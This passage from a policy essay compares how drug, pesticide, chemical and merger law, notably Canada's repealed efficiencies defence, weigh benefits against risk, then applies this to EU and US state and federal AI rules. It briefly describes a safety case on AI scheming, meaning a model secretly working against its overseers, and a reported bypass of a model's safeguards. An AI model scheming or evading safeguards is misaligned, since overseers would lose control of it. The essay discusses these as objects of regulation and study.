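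The FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it, so it may approve a cancer drug with side effects that it would not accept in a cold remedy. This comparison is easier than the one for AI because the person who bears a drug's risks is usually the one who benefits. The company also has to say what the drug is for and test it for that use, whereas a general-purpose AI model has no comparably limited use.

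Trials are much better at proving effectiveness than at ruling out rare harm. Under the statistical rule of three, if nobody in a trial of n people suffers a certain side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, with 95 percent confidence. A trial of 3,000 people without a single death therefore can't rule out a death rate of 1 in 1,000, or a thousand deaths among a million patients. This is why the FDA continues to collect reports of side effects after approval and can withdraw a drug.

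Requiring strict proof has drawbacks too. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs, though others attributed much of the fall to different causes. During the AIDS epidemic, dying patients protested that they couldn't wait for complete trials. In 1992 the FDA created a faster approval route for drugs that treat serious diseases. It accepts early signs of benefit and requires companies to confirm them later, which some have been slow to do.

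American pesticide law requires a comparison closer to the one AI developers make, because pesticides can reach people who never bought them, through food, water or nearby fields. The company seeking registration must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the pesticide poses no unreasonable risk, taking into account its economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. The company still bears this burden if the EPA later proposes to cancel the registration.

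The law uses a stricter test for pesticide residues in food. Since 1996 the EPA has had to find a "reasonable certainty" that they will do no harm, and with narrow exceptions the benefits to farmers can't excuse a failure. The EPA must also normally apply an extra tenfold safety margin to protect children, unless reliable data show that a smaller one is safe. If studies show no harm below 100 units a day and the usual hundredfold margin allows people 1 unit, the extra margin reduces that to 0.1. Missing data can therefore lower the limit for a company's product, and the company can get it raised by doing research that shows a higher limit is safe. In *Tervita*, by contrast, the court counted harm as zero when the evidence to measure it was missing.

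The EPA often waives proof of benefit for farm pesticides, since a farmer can see whether the insects died, but it requires data for products that protect public health, such as disinfectants, whose users can't see whether they work. The same distinction makes sense for AI, since a programmer can judge whether a coding assistant is worth paying for, but a patient can't judge a developer's claim that its model will bring a cure sooner.

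Making companies prove their own case also gives them a reason to cheat. In the 1970s, American investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested chemicals for many manufacturers, had falsified results. Regulators responded with rules on record-keeping and inspection.

### Why AI releases resemble *Tervita*

A frontier developer can count its users, its revenue and the hours its customers save. Frauds and cyberattacks are harder to count, but some leave records. Nobody can count AI-assisted pandemics, because none has happened. A reviewer who considered only what had been measured would include the benefits but leave out the worst danger.

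Suppose a release brings measured benefits of $900 million a year and measured fraud of $50 million. It may also raise the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people, but critics can say only that the increase is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000. At $10 million a life, which probably understates how much a society would pay to avoid such a disaster, the expected loss is between $200 million and $2 billion a year. The benefits outweigh the harms at the low end of that range, but not if the added chance is above about 1 in 12,000 a year.

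Under *Tervita*, if the critics gave no estimate, the danger would count as zero. Even the Federal Court of Appeal's gentler rule might not help them, because under it harm of undetermined size couldn't outweigh significant savings, and $850 million is significant. *Secure Energy* would help if the critics proved the range, since the developer would then have to show benefits of more than $2 billion. But experts in that case roughly agreed on how customers responded to prices, while the estimates for an engineered pandemic in Anthropic's August report differed by a factor of 400. A developer could rarely show benefits above the top of a range that wide, so a regulator would first have to decide which estimates were reasonable.

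Counting unstudied dangers as zero would also give AI developers an incentive not to study them. In *Tervita*, the Commissioner chose not to measure the loss, but with AI the developer itself often decides whether anyone studies a danger.

### Whether a developer can prove safety

The opposite rule would bar developers from releasing a model until they have proved it safe. This appeals to many people, and comparing the harm from each kind of error supports it when a disaster would be extremely harmful. But experience can't prove that a disaster is very unlikely. By the rule of three, showing that a model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year would take about 3,000 years of use without one.

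Engineers do make convincing claims about very rare failures. Checking the aviation limit mentioned earlier through test flights alone would take a billion hours, or 114,000 years, so engineers instead combined known failure rates for parts with evidence that backups wouldn't fail together. Many industries set out such reasoning in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), using an established definition, describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for AI would be much weaker, because researchers have no failure rates for the parts of a neural network, and two safeguards built on similar models may fail together.

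Restricting a safety case to a given environment is also a problem for general-purpose models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examined what happened when RobotCorp, a customer in a trial exercise, tried to rely on Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it. According to the case, the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming inside Google, but this depended partly on Google's oversight. A customer buys the model without that oversight, so it has to design its own controls and prove that they work. A safety case showing that a model is harmless anywhere because it is well aligned would solve this, but the study reported no known example.

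A rule that no company can satisfy is a ban. A ban may be justified if a disaster would be severe enough, but its supporters should defend it as a ban and address what patients would lose and what would happen if other countries ignored it. Such a rule also gives a developer no credit for partial evidence, such as evidence that it has cut a danger by nine-tenths. A standard of proof that rises with the possible damage, as in the table of error costs, would reward such improvements and require near certainty only for the most dangerous models.

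### Dividing the work of proof

Courts sometimes place the burden of proof on whichever side has the facts, and may assume that evidence a party failed to produce would have hurt its case. Both ideas support requiring proof from the developer, which has the test results, misuse records and unreleased models. The Canadian Commissioner could get a court order for a company's documents, but most critics of an AI release have only what the company publishes.

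Independent access would reduce this gap but would not settle who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic let METR review its argument about automated research, so METR could report that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Reviewers would need access to evidence of benefits as well as risks, and the right to publish their own estimates. Even a reviewer who sees everything the company has may find that nobody ran the important test.

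A workable rule could give each side a duty it can meet. Critics would have to describe a credible route to harm and support it with some evidence, such as a test in which the model gave useful help toward that harm, but they wouldn't have to estimate its probability. The developer would have to disclose its tests, prove the benefits it claims, and show that they outweigh the danger across the range of reasonable estimates. If it had not studied a danger, the reviewer would add a fixed safety margin, as the EPA does for children, and the developer could remove the margin by doing the study.

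The amount of proof required could also depend on how easily the developer can reverse the decision. A trial with a hundred vetted laboratories would need less evidence than a public release, and letting anyone download the model would need the most, because nobody can recall the copies. The developer would collect evidence at each stage for use at the next. This staged approach helps least with disasters that come without warning, because a year of safe use by vetted scientists is weak evidence of what a terrorist would do with the same model.

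## Why Canada repealed the efficiencies defence

In 2023, the year Secure lost its case, Parliament abolished the efficiencies defence, which Secure had relied on. Critics had wanted it abolished for two decades, and the first attempt to rewrite it began before the *Superior Propane* litigation had ended.

### A rule for a small trading economy

Until 1986 Canadian merger law was criminal law, and prosecutors almost never won. The reform that year gave merger cases to the Competition Tribunal and added the efficiencies defence. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Holsten, 2003) quotes the government's guide to the bill, which called the old law unsuitable for an economy that was "small and open". The government reasoned that Canadian companies often faced larger foreign rivals, so the law should not stop them from growing to an efficient size.

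Suppose a factory reaches its lowest cost per unit at 100,000 units a year and Canadians buy 120,000. Two competing factories that split the market evenly would each run at 60 percent of the efficient output. A country ten times as large could have a dozen efficient factories competing with each other. In Canada, a merger might raise prices at home but also cut costs enough to win export orders.

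The weakness of this argument is that a company facing foreign suppliers at home usually can't raise its prices much after a merger, so the Tribunal would have little reason to block the merger. The defence therefore mattered most to companies in markets that foreign rivals couldn't serve, such as propane delivery and landfills.

### The failed bill of 2002 to 2004

Dan McTeague, a Liberal member of Parliament, introduced Bill C-249 after the Tribunal approved the propane merger a second time. The bill would have let the Tribunal consider savings only as one factor among others, and only if customers would share in them.

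The gas-cylinder merger described at the start shows how strict that condition can be. Savings rarely protect customers when a merger removes the last rival. If no outside supplier could reach the workshops, the merged firm would make the most money by charging $10 plus half its cost per cylinder, so it would keep the old price of $10 only if its cost fell to zero.

Konrad von Finckenstein, then the Commissioner of Competition, supported the bill. He told a parliamentary committee that the propane result was "unacceptable from a political perspective". The Bureau later changed the phrase on its website to refer to policy. He objected that the defence could allow monopolies and that savings could be used to justify serious harm to consumers, such as rural households in the Yukon. He also argued that, because of free-trade agreements, the economy was no longer what it had been in 1986.

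Holsten replied, correctly, that exports had risen from about 27.5 percent of Canada's output in 1986 to 46 percent in 2000, so the country depended on trade even more than before. But that argument doesn't apply to a propane company that sells only to Canadians. He was more persuasive in objecting that Parliament was about to change the law because of one case, which the Commissioner had arguably lost through poor evidence. In the same journal, the economists Thomas Ross and Ralph Winter argued that the courts had reached a coherent and reasonably predictable rule, close to the total surplus standard except where a merger substantially hurt poor consumers.

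Holsten thought that Parliament would very likely amend or repeal the defence, and hoped that the bill would lapse first. The House of Commons passed the bill, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved in 2004, before the Senate had passed it. The defence survived for almost 20 more years.

### From consultation to repeal

The government consulted the public on competition policy from 17 November 2022 to 31 March 2023. The Bureau submitted more than 50 recommendations, including repeal. Fan and Malo (2023) report in *Bill C-56*, a summary for members of Parliament, that many participants thought a law that allowed anti-competitive mergers undermined its own purpose, and that competition makes companies more efficient in the long run. The government's 1985 guide had also called competition the most effective stimulus to efficiency, so both sides claimed to support an efficient economy.

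The government published its summary of the consultation on 20 September 2023 and introduced Bill C-56 the next day. The bill, whose short title was the Affordable Housing and Groceries Act, also contained a tax rebate for new rental housing. Ministers presented repeal as a way to stop mergers that raised prices and limited choice. The focus on groceries was odd, since none of the mergers publicly known to have benefited from the defence involved food shops.

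The bill became law on 15 December 2023, twelve weeks after its introduction. The old rule still applied to mergers that companies had already notified to the Bureau or substantially completed, so the repeal did not reopen past decisions.

The bill as introduced removed the defence only for mergers, but the final version also removed a matching exception for agreements between competitors. The Competition Bureau's *Important amendments to modernize the Competition Act receive Royal Assent* (2023) gives 15 December 2024 as the start date for that change, which was delayed to give businesses time to comply. Canadian developers who agreed to delay a dangerous AI model could no longer use the exception to defend their agreement if it was found to harm competition, even if a tribunal would have counted averted attacks as gains in efficiency.

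### The case for repeal

The strongest argument for repeal was that customers paid for gains that went to owners. In *Superior Propane*, the Commissioner estimated that customers would pay an extra $40.5 million a year so that the merged company could save $29.2 million. In *Tervita*, oil and gas producers lost a likely price cut of about 10 percent because of savings of less than half a junior employee's salary. These are only two cases, but both outcomes followed from the legal test as the courts applied it, and later companies could have relied on them.

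Critics also complained that nobody checked the savings afterwards. Section 96 did not require a company to deliver the savings it forecast or to report on them. The Tribunal in the propane case counted savings over ten years, but the Commissioner now has one year after completion to challenge a notified merger.

How much a shortfall in forecast savings matters depends on how far the savings exceed the harm. Superior's merger would still have passed the Tribunal's final test if it had achieved only 30 percent of its forecast savings. Secure proved savings of $4.6 million a year, while the upper estimate of yearly harm was at least $4.3 million. Against that estimate, a 7 percent shortfall would have eliminated its advantage even before the Tribunal added the harm already done. Critics had little evidence that companies fell short of their forecasts, partly because the law didn't require anyone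 to collect it.

Litigation was also slow and expensive. The propane case lasted more than four years, and the *Secure Energy* hearing produced more than 40,000 pages of written evidence. Much of that work would have been necessary even without the defence, because the Commissioner still had to prove that the merger harmed competition. Repeal removed the added duty, set out in *Tervita*, to measure that harm in dollars whenever possible.

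The remaining complaint was that Canada stood alone. Von Finckenstein told the committee that the United States considered savings only if prices to consumers did not rise, and that Britain was about to adopt a similar approach. He worried that companies merging in several countries would face conflicting rules. But Australia and New Zealand have long let their competition authorities approve a harmful merger if its benefits to the public are large enough. The companies have to apply for this approval and make the case for the benefits.

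### How many mergers it saved

Supporters said the defence was seldom used and seldom decided a case. Holsten counted one contested merger in more than 15 years that the defence had decided, and *Tervita* was a second. The Bureau also publicly accepted the defence in at least four of its reviews.

| Merger | Who accepted the defence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superior and ICG (propane), 2000 to 2003 | Tribunal | Superior kept ICG |
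| Tervita and the Babkirk site (landfill), 2015 | Supreme Court | Tervita kept the site |
| Superior Plus and Canexus (bleaching chemicals), 2016 | Bureau | The companies dropped the deal after US regulators sued |
| Superior Plus and Canwest (propane), 2017 | Bureau, for some local markets | Superior sold businesses in other markets |
| CN and H&R (refrigerated freight), 2020 | Bureau | CN kept the business |
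| American Iron & Metal and Total Metal Recovery (scrap metal), 2020 | Bureau | The buyer kept the business |

That makes six in 37 years, five of which went ahead at least in part. The true total is probably higher, because the Bureau explains only some of its decisions, and a company with a credible claim could use it to negotiate a smaller sale of assets. In *Competition Bureau Issues Guidance on Efficiencies Claims in Merger Transactions*, the law firm Goodmans advised companies to identify and value their savings early in planning a deal so that they could use them in an in-depth review. This advice suggests that the defence mattered in practice.

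Still, the number is small compared with the number of mergers. The Bureau completed 60 reviews in the first three months of 2026 alone and cleared 57 of them without conditions, according to another law firm, Blakes (2026).

This rarity doesn't favour either side, because if the defence saved few mergers, keeping it did limited damage and removing it would block few useful ones. The kind of merger it saved is more informative. Most of the companies in the table provided local or regional services, and only the Canexus deal, in a chemical that Canada exports, seems to involve the kind of exporter the government had in mind in 1985. That deal also shows the limits of counting gains and losses in only one country, since Canadian law could disregard what American pulp mills would pay, but the US Federal Trade Commission did not.

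The better argument for the defence is that repealing it may block mergers that create more value than they destroy. In the gas example, blocking the merger wastes $60 a day under the total surplus standard. Parliament decided in effect that the workshops should not have to pay for the owners' gain. That is a judgement about fairness, so measuring the savings could not refute it.

### What replaced the defence

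Cost savings can still matter, but only as evidence of how a merger affects competition. Suppose the market leader has 60 percent of sales, and two smaller rivals with 12 and 8 percent merge so that they can afford a modern factory. Their lower costs may let them undercut the leader, which would benefit customers and strengthen competition. Merging companies can still make that argument, but they can no longer concede that their merger harms competition and ask the Tribunal to allow it because of the savings.

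The 2024 amendments require the Tribunal to presume substantial harm if a merger raises the market's concentration index by more than 100 and either the index ends above 1,800 or the merged firm has more than 30 percent of the market. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. To defeat the presumption, the companies must prove the contrary on a balance of probabilities. The original Act had forbidden the Tribunal to find harm from market share or concentration alone.

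A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. A merger of the firms with 12 and 8 percent would raise it by 192, and the leader's share alone accounts for 3,600 of the total, so the presumption applies even though the merger may be good for customers. A merger of two gas suppliers with half the market each would raise the index from 5,000 to 10,000. The presumption treats both mergers as harmful until the companies prove otherwise, although only the smaller rivals have a plausible rebuttal.

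Compared with *Tervita*, this moves much of the risk of missing evidence from the Commissioner to the companies. The Commissioner must prove the market shares but does not have to estimate a deadweight loss. If the companies' evidence leaves the effect on competition unclear, they lose.

### The draft guidelines and their critics

The Competition Bureau's *Proposed Merger Enforcement Guidelines* (2025), still a draft in July 2026, set out how the Bureau would treat savings. A benefit must be verifiable and likely, available only through the merger, and "rivalry-enhancing". Savings from removing a competitor can't justify a harmful merger "regardless of their scale". Savings from job cuts or shared overheads generally don't count unless they directly improve competition, so the savings from the gas merger's closed depot would not count.

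Under C-249, the Tribunal could have considered any saving shared with customers. The Bureau's draft guidelines are stricter, because the saving must also strengthen rivalry, and even well-proven gains are unlikely to change the Bureau's mind when a merger raises serious concerns. But the guidelines only describe how the Bureau expects to act. The Tribunal can take a broader view, because the Act lets it consider any factor relevant to competition in the affected market.

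Rook and Schwartz (2026), in *Competition Bureau Draft Guidelines*, object that the Bureau will hold evidence of savings to a higher standard than evidence of market share, which American guidelines have not done since 1992. A reason for the difference is that a market share describes what has already happened, while a saving is usually forecast by someone who wants the deal. But a market share also depends on a choice about which products to include in the market. If two firms sell 40 percent of a region's frozen vegetables and no fresh ones, and fresh vegetables outsell frozen three to one, they have only 10 percent of a market that includes both.

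Blakes' *New Year, New MEGs* (2025) notes that the draft doesn't explain what evidence companies would need to rebut the presumption. This is a fair complaint, because a burden of proof encourages better evidence only if the side that bears it knows what to collect.

In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Adams, Fruits and colleagues (2026) make a broader objection on behalf of the center, an American research group that is often sceptical of regulation. They ask the Bureau to include savings in its main analysis of a merger's effects. They argue that blocking a good merger causes lasting losses, while the harm from allowing a bad one tends to correct itself as new rivals enter the market. The landfills don't fit that theory well. Tervita's Silverberry site had no nearby rival in 2011, and it was put under separate ownership only after a Tribunal order in 2023. New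 rivals are more likely to appear in businesses that don't need a scarce permit.

The old argument about size has also returned. *Comments to the Competition Bureau of Canada* (2026), from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, links the guidelines to Canada's weak competitiveness, an argument similar to the government's in 1985. The Canadian Bar Association's *Consultation on Draft Updated Merger Enforcement Guidelines* (2026) argues that the Bureau should time the final version to allow for the arrival of a new Commissioner.

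### Mergers since the repeal

The presumption has already affected deals. In March 2026 Welltower agreed to sell four retirement homes, in Victoria, Northwest Vancouver, Brampton and Ottawa, after buying 34 from a competitor. Chartwell, another operator, made a similar agreement that month. Blakes reports that the Bureau applied the presumption to both deals and that the companies' evidence did not rebut it. The Bureau treated the competition as local, so any gains for residents elsewhere would not have excused higher charges in Victoria.

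In August 2026 the Bureau asked the Tribunal to stop Nortera, a processor of canned and frozen vegetables, from buying B&G Foods' Green Giant and Le Sieur brands in Canada. Krane, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen vegetable deal set to be iced by Competition Bureau*, explain that the Bureau relied on the presumption and left fresh vegetables out of its market definition. The Bureau also argued that small northern shops depended more than others on the national brands because they were too small to develop their own.

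Nortera had promoted the benefits of bringing the brands under Canadian ownership. The old defence would at least have let it argue for some of them, because section 96 made effects on exports and imports relevant. Under the new law, Nortera would have had to connect the benefits to competition. BNN Bloomberg's *Nortera, B&G Foods drop merger attempt after competition watchdog steps in* (2026) reports that the companies abandoned the deal in October, so the Tribunal never decided whether Nortera could do this. The Bureau had spent nearly ten months on its review, so repeal has not made every case quick.

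A much larger test may come from Quebecor's proposed $31 billion takeover of Telus, another telecommunications company. *Quebecor-Telus merger will automatically be considered illegal* (Legree, 2026) reports an analysis that the presumption would apply to the deal, though the companies could still complete it if they overcame the presumption.

### Where Canadian law still weighs public benefits

Parliament kept some provisions of the Act that let public benefits excuse a loss of competition. Section 94 prevents the Tribunal from blocking a bank merger once the finance minister has certified it as in the public interest, and the transport minister has a similar power over certain transport mergers. Section 95 protects some joint research and development projects if the project would not otherwise happen, its partners end their agreement when it is finished, and they restrict competition no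 more than the project reasonably requires.

The repeal is weak evidence for the view that AI developers should not count benefits at all. Parliament removed a defence that let a company override a finding of harm by proving its own savings to a tribunal. It left in place other routes, in which a minister takes responsibility for the trade-off or the law limits the harm in advance. Parliament also did not consider how to treat benefits such as a cure for a disease, because the mergers that prompted the change offered cheaper propane deliveries and lower overheads.

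Ministers sometimes use their power to put other benefits ahead of competition. In February 2021 the government approved Air Canada's purchase of Transat, a rival airline and holiday company that the pandemic had badly weakened, although the Commissioner had found that it would harm competition. Ministers attached conditions on jobs and routes, but the companies abandoned the deal two months later because they expected the European Commission to reject it. Ministers may be swayed by lobbying, much as a tribunal may be by optimistic forecasts, and may publish less of their reasoning. But voters can remove a government that makes a bad trade-off, and the general public has no such vote on who runs Anthropic or any other frontier developer.

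## Whether AI laws let benefits excuse risk

Canada's Parliament once let benefits fully excuse a harmful merger, but now lets them count only as evidence of whether a merger is harmful. Lawmakers who regulate dangerous products have tried other arrangements, most of which follow one of four designs.

Under a full defence, an authority that has found a harm must still allow the activity if the benefits are large enough. The efficiencies defence worked this way. Where benefits are one factor among several, the authority weighs them against the danger, the quality of the evidence and the people exposed, without a fixed formula. American pesticide registration works roughly like that. Under a risk limit, the authority doesn't consider benefits, which is mostly the case for the American rule on pesticide residues in food. In a two-stage design, the authority first decides, without considering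 benefits, whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the authority must reduce it, and considers benefits only in choosing how and how quickly.

### How the two-stage design works for chemicals

Congress adopted the two-stage design for industrial chemicals after an earlier design failed. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but the EPA had to weigh costs and benefits in deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, and it had to choose the least burdensome rule that would protect people. After ten years of work, the EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989.

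A federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991), partly because the agency had not shown that milder rules would fail. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would cost between $128 million and $227 million and save three lives over 13 years, or at least $43 million a life. The court's objection to the pipe ban was reasonable. But the EPA banned no other existing chemical under this power in the next 25 years, although some were surely more dangerous than asbestos pipe.

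In 2016 Congress told the EPA to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". The agency must also consider groups who face more exposure than most, such as workers. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule that removes that risk, and it considers costs and benefits when choosing between possible rules. It can exempt a use for a limited time, for example if the use is critical and no safer substitute is feasible, or if the use brings a substantial benefit to health compared with the alternatives.

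In 2024, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. It gave companies that make chlorine with asbestos filters five to twelve years to convert their plants, because water utilities need chlorine to purify drinking water. The need for clean water gave these companies more time but did not change the EPA's finding that the asbestos was too dangerous.

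The separation is imperfect because officials may hesitate to make a finding they know will close factories, and the word "unreasonable" leaves them discretion.

The act's rules for new chemicals are closer to an AI developer's situation. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing, and it cannot start until the agency reaches a decision. If the agency lacks the information to judge the risk, it must restrict the chemical until the company supplies that information. Missing evidence counts against the company, the reverse of what happened in *Tervita*.

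### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale dangers to health, safety or society. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), developers that don't follow it must show by other means that they comply.

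The code's fourth commitment is the closest thing in current AI rules to a risk limit. A developer that signs the code must divide each major risk into levels, mostly according to what a model can do, and explain how it uses those levels to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the model again.

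The code mentions benefits only in its opening principles, not in this procedure. Those principles encourage safeguards that reduce a danger while preserving useful abilities, such as those needed for biomedical research. As in the chemicals act, benefits can affect the choice of safeguard but do not excuse the risk.

However, each developer writes its own criteria. A company could call a higher risk acceptable because it thinks its model is useful, and the code does not expressly forbid this. The code does make such reasoning easier to check. Before selling a model, the developer must send the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Anthropic's published determinations don't include such conditions for their claims about benefits.

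The Commission can also overrule a developer. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information, examine models and order recalls from 2 August 2026. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. General EU law requires any recall order to be proportionate, so a developer could argue against a recall on the grounds that patients or businesses would lose too much.

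### Three state laws that rely on disclosure

No American state currently bans developers from releasing a model because it is too dangerous. In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's successor, SB 53, as "much narrower" and based on transparency.

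SB 53, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions benefits only in its opening findings, where legislators wrote that AI could bring advances in medicine and wildfire prevention and that policy should balance the benefits against material risks. The binding sections don't require anyone to do that balancing. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty.

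SB 53 settles some questions about whose losses count. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Investors' losses from a fall in the value of a company's shares don't count as damage.

Under the law's baseline for marginal risk, information from a model doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if people can find something substantially similar in a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot. The European code does take other models into account when it exempts a model from the security commitment because a more capable one is free to download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

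SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer follows its own framework. It has no similar ban on false claims about benefits. A company could face a penalty under SB 53 for hiding a biological danger, but not for falsely claiming medical breakthroughs. Only other laws, such as those on advertising and investor fraud, would cover those claims.

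New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally prohibited large developers from releasing a model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed this ban. The amendments also dropped a requirement for yearly independent audits and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had opened negotiations by proposing text almost identical to California's.

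The removal also affected how the law treats benefits. American courts usually judge whether a risk is unreasonable partly by how useful the conduct is. If the state had sued a developer over a release, the developer would probably have pointed to the benefits in its defense, and a judge would have heard both sides. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still praises AI's benefits in its findings but leaves out California's sentence about balancing them against risks.

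The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still contains one ban on release. From January 2027, large developers may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of their ownership, addresses and contacts, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A new state office can also demand further information to promote safety and transparency, and it could arguably use that power to ask developers for the evidence behind their claims of benefit.

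Illinois adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026 and that the audits start in 2028. In the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. That text doesn't mention benefits. An auditor could find that a company had fully followed its framework even if the framework allowed a reckless release.

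| Rule | Where benefits appear | Who judges the risk | Can an authority stop a risky release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Opening principles, on preserving useful abilities | The developer, then the Commission | Yes, including by recall |
| California SB 53 | Findings only | The developer | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Findings only | The developer | No, unless the developer hasn't filed its statement |
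| Illinois SB 315 | Nowhere | The developer, with an auditor checking compliance | No, unless the developer hasn't filed its statement |

The three state laws fit none of the four designs because they contain no test that a model must pass. They help outsiders criticise a developer's decision but leave the decision with the developer.

### Federal practice in 2026

The federal government has stopped a release without any published test. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order requires officials to develop a classified way of measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing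 such a model to trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

The only benefit known to have influenced the order was national advantage. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version in May because, he said, the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", as PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports. This concern for one country's gains affected how much power the government took over all developers.

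On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action on Fable 5 a "chaotic" ban on its use by foreigners. Customers went without the models for 19 days, until 1 July.

According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards, and it applied no formal test or agreed threshold. Transformer also notes the administration's poor relations with Anthropic, which made it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason. Since the government published no criteria, it is unclear whether officials considered what hospitals, programmers or researchers would lose.

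The legal basis was doubtful too. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as exporting it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that answers a model has not yet written don't exist, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said potential access doesn't count as an export. The government could have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but in 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created the right category. Just Security argues that a mandatory licence would need authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress.

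Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the new framework "voluntary" in name only and reports that officials finished it in early August but did not publish it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

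One good reason to keep the threshold secret is that a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to score just below the line. Officials could still publish the general criteria, including whether benefits count, without revealing the test. The James Madison Institute opposes giving the federal government power to block releases, warning that any such power "will inevitably become a tool of political power". It prefers that developers voluntarily share new models with the Commerce Department's testing centre a few weeks before release. The government would then be informed but have no veto, and the developer would still judge the benefits.

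### Proposals from the developers

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these measures requires a developer to prove benefits, which fits Amodei's view that developers should reduce the danger instead of asking whether the benefits are worth it. Congress would still have to decide whether officials could consider lost benefits when deciding whether to block a training run.

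The waiting period seems to be a small burden on customers. It would apply to using the model to build its successor, so patients and businesses could use the model in the meantime. They would get the successor two or three months later than otherwise.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that leading companies would use regulation to protect their position. The worry is reasonable, because a company with billions of dollars of revenue can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new rival can't. But the power to block training would mainly affect the leading companies, since few others can train models that strong. Leading companies have also lobbied for weaker regulation. Route Fifty reports that California made significant changes to SB 53 at the request of powerful developers.

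Sacks's charge would be stronger against a law that let benefits fully excuse risk. An established developer can cite thousands of hospitals and laboratories that use its models, while a start-up with a safer model may have no customers. Such a law would therefore favour incumbents more than a risk limit would.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November, according to The Next Web. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Taken literally, that is a risk limit that no cure or amount of wealth would justify crossing. But because the proposal relies on an agreement between developers, the companies would judge each other's safeguards, and competition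 law might hinder the agreement.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It also can't distinguish useful abilities from dangerous ones. A model excellent at cancer research and one excellent at hacking could have the same score, and a limit based on it would hold back both.

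### One model under each design

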